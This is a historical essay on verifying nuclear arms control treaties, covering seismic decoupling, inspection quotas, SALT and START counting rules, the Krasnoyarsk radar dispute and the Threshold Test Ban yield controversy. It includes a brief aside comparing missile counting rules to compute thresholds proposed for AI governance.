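In an ordinary underground test, the explosive is packed tightly, or "tamped", in rock. The explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which creates strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so the pressure on them is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock gives slightly and then springs back. Most of the energy stays in the gas, and the seismic waves are weaker. The decoupling factor is the ratio of the signal from a tamped explosion to the signal from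 a cavity explosion of the same yield.

Latter calculated that the factor could be as high as 300, so a 300 kt explosion could look like a tamped 1 kt explosion. He opposed a test ban and Bethe supported one, but they presented the theory together in 1959. Their Soviet counterparts were appalled. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Barth writes that the Soviets rejected the theory as speculation. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets eventually admitted it was valid in principle but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

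American experimenters soon tested the decoupling theory with chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine. They fired charges of 20 pounds to a ton in spherical cavities and compared them with tamped charges of equal size. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* reports that the theory predicted a decoupling factor of 130 and that the experiment confirmed that decoupling occurs.

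Vela Uniform's Salmon and Sterling shots in Mississippi then tested the theory with nuclear explosions. In 1964 Salmon, a tamped 5.3 kt explosion, blew out a cavity in the salt with a radius of about 17 meters. In 1966 scientists set off Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity. They compared its signals with those from Salmon and from a tamped chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby hole, according to the USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967). The decoupling factor was about 72, so Sterling's 380 tons produced signals like those of a tamped explosion of roughly 5 tons. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) recounts that a calculation made just before the shot had predicted a factor of about 125.

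Decoupling was therefore real, and 72 is a large factor, though only about a quarter of Latter's 300. It was less clear that a government could use it for a secret test of military value. By the National Research Council's figures, fully decoupling a 5 kt explosion in salt 900 meters underground requires a cavity about 73 meters across, so a government would have to remove some 200,000 cubic meters of salt in secret. The required volume grows in proportion to the yield, so Latter's 300 kt bomb would need a cavity about 285 meters across at that depth. Blasting out the cavity with another bomb would be hard to hide, because the first explosion has to be 14 to 20 times as large as the one to be hidden.

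The Americans had trouble building a cavity even when they didn't have to hide it. In 1962 they planned one for a 100-ton shot and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

In 1976, the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kt in a cavity 74 meters across at Azgir in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to decouple the explosion fully, and the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than a tamped explosion's. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

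Opponents of a ban tended to start from the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, and supporters from the practical obstacles to cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes decoupling as a genuine problem that opponents could use to argue that any remaining possibility of cheating made a ban unacceptable. In March 1963, Romney was still giving Congress a decoupling factor of 200. That estimate was defensible before the Sterling test, but it gave Congress little idea of how hard the cavity would be to build. Decoupling remained one of the main objections to a ban for 50 years, yet the National Research Council notes that the United States never gave priority to experiments on it except at very small yields. This suggests that Washington was less worried than some of the speeches implied.

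The Council now judges that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt are not credible for the countries that concern the United States. This judgment relies on many modern stations close to possible test sites, which record high-frequency waves that a cavity muffles less. An American senator in 1963 had neither such a network nor the Sterling result, and could reasonably have worried more.

### Three inspections or seven?

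Because monitors could not identify every event, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many they could visit. The United States first wanted to inspect every unidentified event of 5 kt or more, which after Hardtack II could have meant hundreds of inspections a year. The Soviet Union said the number should be a political decision. In February 1960 the United States moved toward this view by proposing a fixed annual quota of inspections. It also proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought was about 20 kt. In March the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit, provided that nobody tested below it in the meantime, but did not accept the quota.

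| When | Annual inspections Washington wanted in the Soviet Union | Annual inspections Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No number given |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | 0 |

The Soviet offer of December 1962 may have rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. If Khrushchev was sincere, he thought he had met the American demand until Kennedy gave a figure about three times as high.

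Seven inspections wasn't a technical minimum either. In February 1963, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, privately told CIA director John McCone that official policy called for ten inspections but he thought six would be acceptable. McCone recorded this in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). A few weeks later the public figure was seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

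Agreement on the number of inspections would not have produced a treaty by itself. Foster told Soviet negotiators in January that a quota would be futile if other rules could block the inspections, but his own government hadn't settled the details. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned in his *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the United States had no clear position on many important issues.

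### Black boxes and the fear of spies

Better instruments inside the Soviet Union could reduce the number of inspections needed. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, known as black boxes, that would record automatically. Khrushchev (1962) wrote that month that he could accept two or three on the territory of each nuclear power, and others near its borders.

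Kennedy objected partly to where the boxes would go. The three sites that Khrushchev named lay outside the most active earthquake zones. Stations there would help to detect events, but the Americans mainly needed to identify earthquakes, so they wanted stations near the active zones, around Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three. In January 1963 the sides held ten private meetings in New York and Washington and exchanged lists of stations and measurements of background noise, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But the Soviets still offered only three boxes, and Foster's position called for ten.

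Black boxes also appealed to Moscow because, unlike inspectors, they could not travel around and observe military bases. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures while inspectors traveled, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within the inspection area. This did not reassure Khrushchev. In July 1963 he compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and not the bacon in the room. When the US envoy Averell Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records the exchange.

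The worry about spying was reasonable. Every inspection of a country that keeps the ban is of an innocent event, so the country gains little from it except the other side's confidence. But fear of espionage cannot fully explain the Soviet refusal. At that same meeting, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to airfields, ports and railway junctions in agreed zones to guard against surprise attack, in return for Soviet inspectors on Western territory. He was evidently willing to risk some spying for an arrangement he valued more.

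### What difference would four more inspections have made?

Here is an illustrative calculation. A country has 100 unidentified seismic events a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random. With a quota of three, the chance that they visit the test in any one year is 3%. If the country tests once a year for five years, the chance that they visit at least one test is

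1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

With a quota of seven it is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

Seven inspections would be about twice as effective as three, but the country would still have a 70% chance of completing all five tests without inspectors visiting any of them.

Before choosing which events to inspect, inspectors could use satellite photographs, intercepted messages and better seismic data to rule out many innocent ones, so their choice would not be random. Foster expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought that American intelligence might eliminate as many as half, leaving about 25. The table shows the chance of visiting at least one of the five tests, assuming that real tests are never ruled out.

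| Suspicious events left each year | Quota of three | Quota of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 30% |
| 50 | 27% | 53% |
| 25 | 47% | 81% |

Inspections are more useful when they cover a larger share of suspicious events, so three among 25 are considerably better than seven among 100. Cutting the list from 100 events to about 43 does as much good as raising the quota from three inspections to seven. On these assumptions, the United States could have gained as much from well-placed seismic stations as from winning the argument over the quota.

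Targeting can also fail. If the tester disguises the explosion well enough that analysts rule it out, the chance of a visit falls to zero under either quota. Foster was relying heavily on intercepted communications, and McCone raised a version of this problem when he pointed out that the Soviet Union could avoid interception by using land lines.

Inspectors might also fail to find proof of a real test. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3 kt device called Gnome in New Mexico. Seismologists' estimate of its location was so far off that the real site would have fallen outside the 200 square kilometers that inspectors could search under an earlier Soviet proposal. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometers instead of about 350 meters, so they would have classified it as an earthquake. If inspectors find proof on only half their visits to the sites of real tests, the 81%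 in the table falls to 53%. Foster's staff still thought that, although the Soviet Union might get away with a single small explosion or a few, monitors would probably discover a series large enough to be useful.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

American officials considered a ban that excluded underground tests in December 1958, and Eisenhower proposed one the following April. Khrushchev rejected it because the United States could go on testing underground, and he rejected a similar Western draft in August 1962. On 2 July 1963 he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without insisting on a moratorium on underground tests.

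When Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham arrived in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev told them that under a ban on all tests he would still accept black boxes, but no longer even two or three inspections. Harriman said that American scientists still considered inspections necessary to identify underground events, and suggested that the two sides' scientists meet. Khrushchev saw no point in a meeting if the talks covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Within days the negotiators had abandoned the comprehensive ban. The text they completed on 25 July closely followed the Western draft of the previous summer.

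The negotiators left verification out of the 1963 treaty because both governments assumed that national technical means would be enough. For underground tests, the governments did not agree that remote sensors were enough, or on how many on-site inspections should make up for the sensors' limits.

Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress would probably not have supported a comprehensive ban even if the Soviets had accepted an American inspection quota. A treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Kennedy wanted a larger majority than that.

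Some of the opposition had little to do with detecting Soviet tests. McCone complained that a comprehensive treaty would stop the United States from improving its weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that the country maintain an extensive underground testing program. Better seismology would have resolved the fear of Soviet cheating, but people who wanted to keep testing would still have opposed a comprehensive ban.

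By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had designed. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

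## How did missile treaties settle what would count as evidence?

When missile talks began in 1969, negotiators avoided the quarrel over inspectors that had blocked a full test ban by concentrating on limits that satellites could check. A missile can be hidden in a warehouse, but a silo takes months to build, can't be moved and is visible in satellite photographs. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled compliance disputes for the United States, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that Washington switched its planning from limits on missiles to limits on launchers around 1966, and that launchers were easier to monitor.

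### Making satellites legitimate

In the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats denounced satellite photography as espionage. The 1972 ABM Treaty settled the dispute between the two superpowers. In Article XII, each side agreed to check compliance with its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. The SALT I interim agreement on offensive missiles contained the same promises. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

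The ban on interference prohibited either side from blinding or shooting down a satellite that was checking compliance. In 1975 American analysts investigated whether Soviet lasers had dazzled US satellites, and concluded that the glare came from fires along broken gas pipelines. The ban on concealment was looser because it did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

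Good photographs could not settle whether a missile was allowed if the negotiators had not agreed on a definition. In 1972 the Americans wanted a common definition of a "heavy" missile. The Soviet delegation refused, so the Americans announced their own, which covered any missile significantly larger than the largest light one then in service. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, and Washington complained about its size. American intelligence knew how large the missile was, but the State Department acknowledged that deploying it broke no rule. In the 1979 SALT II treaty, the two sides agreed on a dividing line based on weight. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said they were observing it.

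### Counting rules

By the 1970s one missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A satellite could count silos but could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. SALT II (1979) dealt with this through a counting rule, which worked in three steps:

1. Each side watched the other's test flights. Once a missile of a given type had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one.
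2. Every launcher of a type developed and tested to fire such missiles counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever was inside.
3. Satellites counted the launchers, and each side compared the total with the treaty's ceilings. The ceiling for multiple-warhead launchers on land was 820.

The rule mattered at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In October 1972, US intelligence estimated that they had 120 launchers for the SS-11, according to a document published by The Black Vault. The SS-11 was not on SALT II's list of multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union later added SS-19s, which had flown with six warheads, to both fields, and the Americans could not reliably tell the two kinds of silo apart. The negotiators therefore agreed to count every launcher in both fields as a multiple-warhead launcher.

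Suppose 80 of 120 such launchers held SS-19s and 40 held single-warhead missiles (the split is invented). The treaty would still count all 120 as multiple-warhead launchers. The Soviet Union could then have only 700 more elsewhere (820 − 120), 40 fewer than if the treaty counted only the 80. In return, it would not have to let anyone look inside a silo. The Americans would not have to worry that the Soviet Union had secretly put SS-19s in the other 40 silos, which would have added 40 × (6 − 1) = 200 warheads. But they still wouldn't know what the silos contained, and they had to accept the same kind of rule for their own forces.

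A counting convention can also badly misstate the number of warheads in a force. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. A rule based on the tested maximum would give 700 warheads for every hundred missiles, when the real number was at most 300. SALT II recorded an American promise not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. It also limited how many times a missile could maneuver to release a warhead during a test, even if it released nothing, because a crew could otherwise practice releasing warheads the missile wasn't carrying.

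Critics pointed out that the treaty counted launchers and left spare missiles largely out of the total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described a Soviet exercise in reloading silos and argued that the rule almost invited a sudden breakout. SALT II did ban systems for rapid reloading, but a spare missile in a shed is much harder to photograph than a silo. (Some proposals for AI would use training compute as a counting rule, with the amount of computation standing in for what a model can do.)

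### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could argue. From 1973 it met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers from each side. It had no neutral chairman and could not issue rulings. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this privacy let a government ask about an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately deciding that the treaty was collapsing.

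A State Department report printed with the Senate hearing describes how some of the early disputes ended:

| Question | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In 1973 the Americans saw new Soviet silos. Were they extra launchers? | They were launch-control centers. | The Americans gathered more intelligence, agreed, and closed the matter in 1977. |
| Had the Soviet Union tested an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles? | No, and the treaty allowed such radars to be used for range safety and measurement. | The activity stopped soon afterward. |
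| Were American shelters over Minuteman silos a form of concealment? | They protected the work from the weather. | The United States made them almost 50% smaller, then stopped using them in 1979. |

The silo question was the only one of the three that the two sides settled by agreeing on the facts. The Americans never established what the radar had been doing, and the two governments never agreed whether the shelters had broken the rules. In both cases the accused side changed its behavior without admitting anything, which was probably easier to do in private.

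Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under President Ronald Reagan, took a much harsher view of the Commission, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that it was a technical forum for ambiguities when the real problem was violations. He argued that the previous administration had settled its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had already done. His criticism is unfair to the silo case, but the Commission did depend on the accused side being willing to explain itself or stop.

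### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Work had begun several years earlier, but cloud and the long northern nights had delayed the discovery.

A radar that warns of a missile attack can look much like one that guides a defense against it. The ABM Treaty dealt with this by using a radar's location and direction as a proxy for its purpose. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

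This should have settled the matter, but the two sides had also agreed on an exception for large radars that track objects in space. Soviet officials said Krasnoyarsk was one. The exception depended on the radar's purpose, so the two sides were again arguing about something a satellite could not photograph.

American officials disagreed about the radar's purpose too. Some feared it would direct a nationwide missile defense. A June 1986 CIA report concluded that it was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had built it inland to be near transportation and save money. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes this report and several internal Soviet papers. The radar violated the treaty under either American explanation, because the treaty did not allow a new early-warning radar there.

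The Americans raised the radar in the Commission in 1983, but this did not settle the dispute. Moscow's own experts already had enough evidence. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms specialist, wrote in a note that George Washington University has published that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviet government continued to deny this for almost three years.

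In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress to the radar site, where the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that Moscow dismantle the radar. By July 1988 Reagan's staff was proposing to tell Moscow that there would be no START treaty until it resolved the violation, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* that Moscow offered that month to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years.

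Gorbachev dropped his conditions in September 1989. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a paper on how to bargain over the radar. Dismantling began by May 1990.

Since 1983, the photographs had shown where the radar was and which way it faced. Arms Control Wonk (2019) attributes the outcome to Gorbachev's desire for a treaty cutting long-range missiles, which gave him a reason to accept the embarrassment.

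### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned an entire class of missiles, including those in storage. Many of the weapons traveled on trucks, so satellites alone could not have verified the treaty. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and updated the lists every six months. Inspectors checked the first lists, watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year during the first three years.

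The treaty also let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors worked around the clock at its gates, measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, and could X-ray missile canisters. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

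START extended inspections to long-range missiles and improved access to telemetry, the radio data a missile sends during a test flight. Analysts use these data to help work out how much a missile can lift and how many warheads it can release. SALT II had banned encrypting telemetry only when this impeded verification, so the two sides could disagree about which data mattered. START banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry from its test flights.

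Graybeal had described secrecy as a national asset and said the Soviets expected something in return for giving it up. Under Gorbachev that expectation became easier to meet. He wanted deep cuts in weapons, and the US Senate was unlikely to approve them without inspections. He also saw some advantage in openness. In 1986 he let a private American group set up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site, over his military's objections, to help show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. That September his government accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe.

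Soviet secrecy sometimes hid weakness. In February 1987 Velikhov suggested showing Americans the Sary Shagan test site, where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. Party officials turned him down, partly because visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Americans visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel called what he saw "sort of a relic". Hoffman gives Velikhov's tours much of the credit for breaking down secrecy, though the INF Treaty also needed a decision by Gorbachev.

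The Americans had secrets to protect as well. In 1987 they proposed inspections of suspect sites anywhere in either country. When Moscow showed it was willing, US officials worried about Soviet inspectors entering American weapons plants and intelligence sites, and withdrew the proposal.

With inspectors on the ground, the treaties could rely less on conventions. Here is how each would count one deployed missile of a new type that had been tested with ten warheads but carried four:

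| Treaty | What the missile adds to the count |
|---|---|
| SALT I | 1 launcher |
| SALT II | 1 multiple-warhead launcher |
| START | 10 warheads |
| New START | 4 warheads |

START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, taken from an agreed list for existing types and from the highest number tested for new ones. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors checked the declared number by counting covered objects on a missile they had chosen. They did not measure whether each object was a real warhead. New START still used a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead even though some could carry many more.

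Baker found no known major failures in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, though successful cheating would not appear in the record. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty ended without an agreed finding.

### What ended with New START

The United States and Russia began losing evidence well before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation three years later. When the treaty expired, its legal limits ended, as did the duty to restore inspections and data exchanges.

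Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they are much less useful for counting warheads. The United States had reduced all its land-based missiles to one warhead each, according to PIR Center (2021), but the Minuteman III can carry three. If American crews put the other two back, Russian satellites probably could not detect the change.

New START had also renewed the bans on concealment and on interfering with national technical means. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty still prohibits interference, but only with systems used to verify its own limit on underground tests. A separate 1988 agreement provides for advance notice of missile launches. No new treaty has replaced New START's limits or inspections.

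## How was the dispute over the size of Soviet tests resolved?

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited tests to 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could detect an explosion of that size and recognize it as nuclear, so the two governments argued about yield. For more than a decade, Washington suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit.

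The choice of 150 kt had more to do with American weapons programs than with seismology. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kt and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt. Foreign stations could readily have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons programs.

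The negotiators knew that measuring yield would be difficult. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that even the people who designed the tests could not predict or measure yields precisely. The two sides therefore agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, so that each could calibrate its seismic estimates of the other's explosions.

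The data exchange was to begin only after ratification. President Jimmy Carter, who wanted a complete ban, withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Some senators later opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, although ratification would have provided the data needed to measure them better. From 1976 both governments observed the limit without exchanging data.

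### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. First they measure the explosion's body-wave magnitude from the opening seconds of the signal at many stations:

mb = log (A ÷ T) + C

A is the height of the largest swing in nanometers, T is the duration of that swing in seconds, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results, then convert the average into a yield with a formula of the kind the two sides had argued over in 1959. The formula Americans used for the new treaty came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

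That formula did not work for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of passing body waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it transmits them with little loss. An explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations than an identical explosion in Nevada.

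An American test had already revealed the problem. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to Long Shot, an 80 kt explosion in Alaska in 1965, they got a yield of 300 kt.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the two sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

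A legal Soviet test of 150 kt therefore has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 ≈ 6.08

An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67

or about 470 kt, three times the limit. The National Academies give slightly different coefficients, which turn the same test into about 420 kt.

The remedy is to subtract a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The dispute came to center on the size of that correction, because a difference of a few tenths of a magnitude unit could make a legal test look like a serious violation.

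| Correction subtracted from mb | Apparent yield of a 150 kt Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kt |
| 0.2 | About 260 kt |
| 0.35 | About 170 kt |
| 0.4 | About 150 kt |

These figures only illustrate the error, because the US government kept its own coefficients secret.

### Who wanted a larger correction?

According to Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987), studies inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s. Jack Evernden, a seismologist, did some of this work himself. The government did not accept the conclusion. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint.

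In 1977 the center's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data indicated. Evernden and Marsh write that the adopted value was 0.2, that the evidence already supported at least 0.40, and that the government never explained its choice. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That is a reasonable aim for military planners, who may prefer to overestimate an adversary, but a poor basis for accusations, because a low correction makes legal tests near the limit look illegal.

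The accusations came under President Ronald Reagan. An advisory committee quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* admitted that the evidence was ambiguous and allowed no definitive conclusion, but still found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The administration made the same charge in its reports to Congress.

Skeptics of a larger correction could fairly point out that no American had independently measured the yield of a Soviet test, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any assumed correction "at best an educated guess". But seismologists could check the correction against surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared body waves with surface waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, body waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. The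 two sets of estimates agreed best with a correction of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic.

Critics also pointed out that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviets had obeyed it at first and then begun to violate it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviets might simply have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It also reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kt, depending on the method used to estimate their size, and that about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when measured the same way. Some readings above the limit are inevitable when a country tests close to it, since about half of all 150 kt explosions will measure slightly above 150 kt.

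Some supporters of a larger correction worked on nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory studied the whole pattern of Soviet tests and concluded that it was consistent with a 150 kt limit. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University geophysicist who had been on the 1974 delegation, argued publicly that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields. British seismologists had also produced lower estimates, which Ifft says the Americans eventually accepted as more accurate.

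The US government lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in stages. It raised the correction several times after 1977, and Gordon (1986) reported in The New York Times that the CIA had adopted a new method that produced lower estimates. The government nevertheless continued to accuse the Soviet Union of a likely violation. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency, William Burns, told Congress that the evidence for one had grown stronger. Asked why, he replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which made compliance uncertain but was not evidence of cheating. The government dropped the "likely violation" wording in February 1990.

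### What a factor of two meant

Officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150 kt explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kt. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the later testing talks, warned Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might therefore have been 300 kt.

He was describing an unlikely case. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300 kt explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or below, and about the same chance of being measured at more than 600 kt. A cheater could not control the direction of the error and would run the risk again with every test.

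This reassurance applies only to random errors, which vary from test to test. Seismologists can also reduce these by combining independent measurements. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, the combined factor is

2^(1 ÷ √3) ≈ 1.5

A mistaken bias correction shifts every estimate for a site in the same direction, so averaging more tests does not remove the error. The best remedy was to record an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield the Americans knew from another measurement.

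### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

The private group that Gorbachev allowed near Semipalatinsk in 1986 was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization. In late 1985, Thomas Cochran and two colleagues at the Council had begun discussing whether private citizens could monitor nuclear tests. In May 1986, the Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around the Semipalatinsk site and three near the Nevada site.

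American researchers set up the first Kazakh station on 9 July 1986. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes sites on granite hills, with boreholes 70 to 100 meters deep to get the instruments away from surface noise. The scientists wanted to measure that noise and learn how well seismic waves traveled through the region. American foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie, paid most of the American share of the costs.

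The stations could not settle the yield dispute directly. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether to let the Americans record any tests after the moratorium. Cochran thought Moscow might not want foreigners to measure its explosions precisely. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, and under a new agreement that June, the partners moved all three stations.

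In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists made useful measurements with chemical explosives, firing two 9-ton charges and one 20-ton charge in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1 for the smaller charges but only 2.7 for the larger one, which blew out of the ground and lost much of its energy. For a well-buried 9-ton explosion, the Semipalatinsk formula predicts about 2.9 and the Nevada formula about 2.3. The Semipalatinsk formula fits far better, though this is only a rough check because both formulas come from much larger nuclear explosions.

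Washington was slow to take up the opportunity. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even though it was complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. It preferred a method that required American equipment at the test site.

### Measuring an explosion with a cable

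The method was called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. It works as follows:

1. A crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb, and lowers an electrical cable past the depth of the bomb.
2. The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock, which crushes the cable and short-circuits it.
3. Instruments at the surface repeatedly measure how much intact cable remains, which shows how far the shock has traveled.
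4. Analysts compare the shock's speed with a formula based on earlier tests. A larger explosion drives a faster shock.

Because the cable is so close to the bomb, the hot rock deep under Nevada has no effect on the result. But the method is very sensitive to distance. For a very strong shock, the estimated energy rises with roughly the fifth power of the radius reached in a given time. If the true radius is 15 meters and the crew's survey is wrong by one meter, the estimate can be too high by a factor of

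(16 ÷ 15)^5 ≈ 1.4

Van der Vink and Paine give a similar figure, an error of about 50 kt for each meter when the yield is near 150 kt.

The Reagan administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kt, if Americans had tested in the same kind of rock. It based this on four experiments in Nevada. Analysts also had to know which part of the recording to use. For one American explosion of 62 kt in granite, a wide stretch of the data gave an average of 110 kt, while a narrower stretch, chosen from experience with that rock, gave 60 kt.

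The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could also measure yields to within a factor of 1.3 if the Soviet test site were calibrated. It suggested calibrating the site by measuring a few explosions with CORRTEX. Seismometers could then measure later tests, so foreign crews would not have to attend every one.

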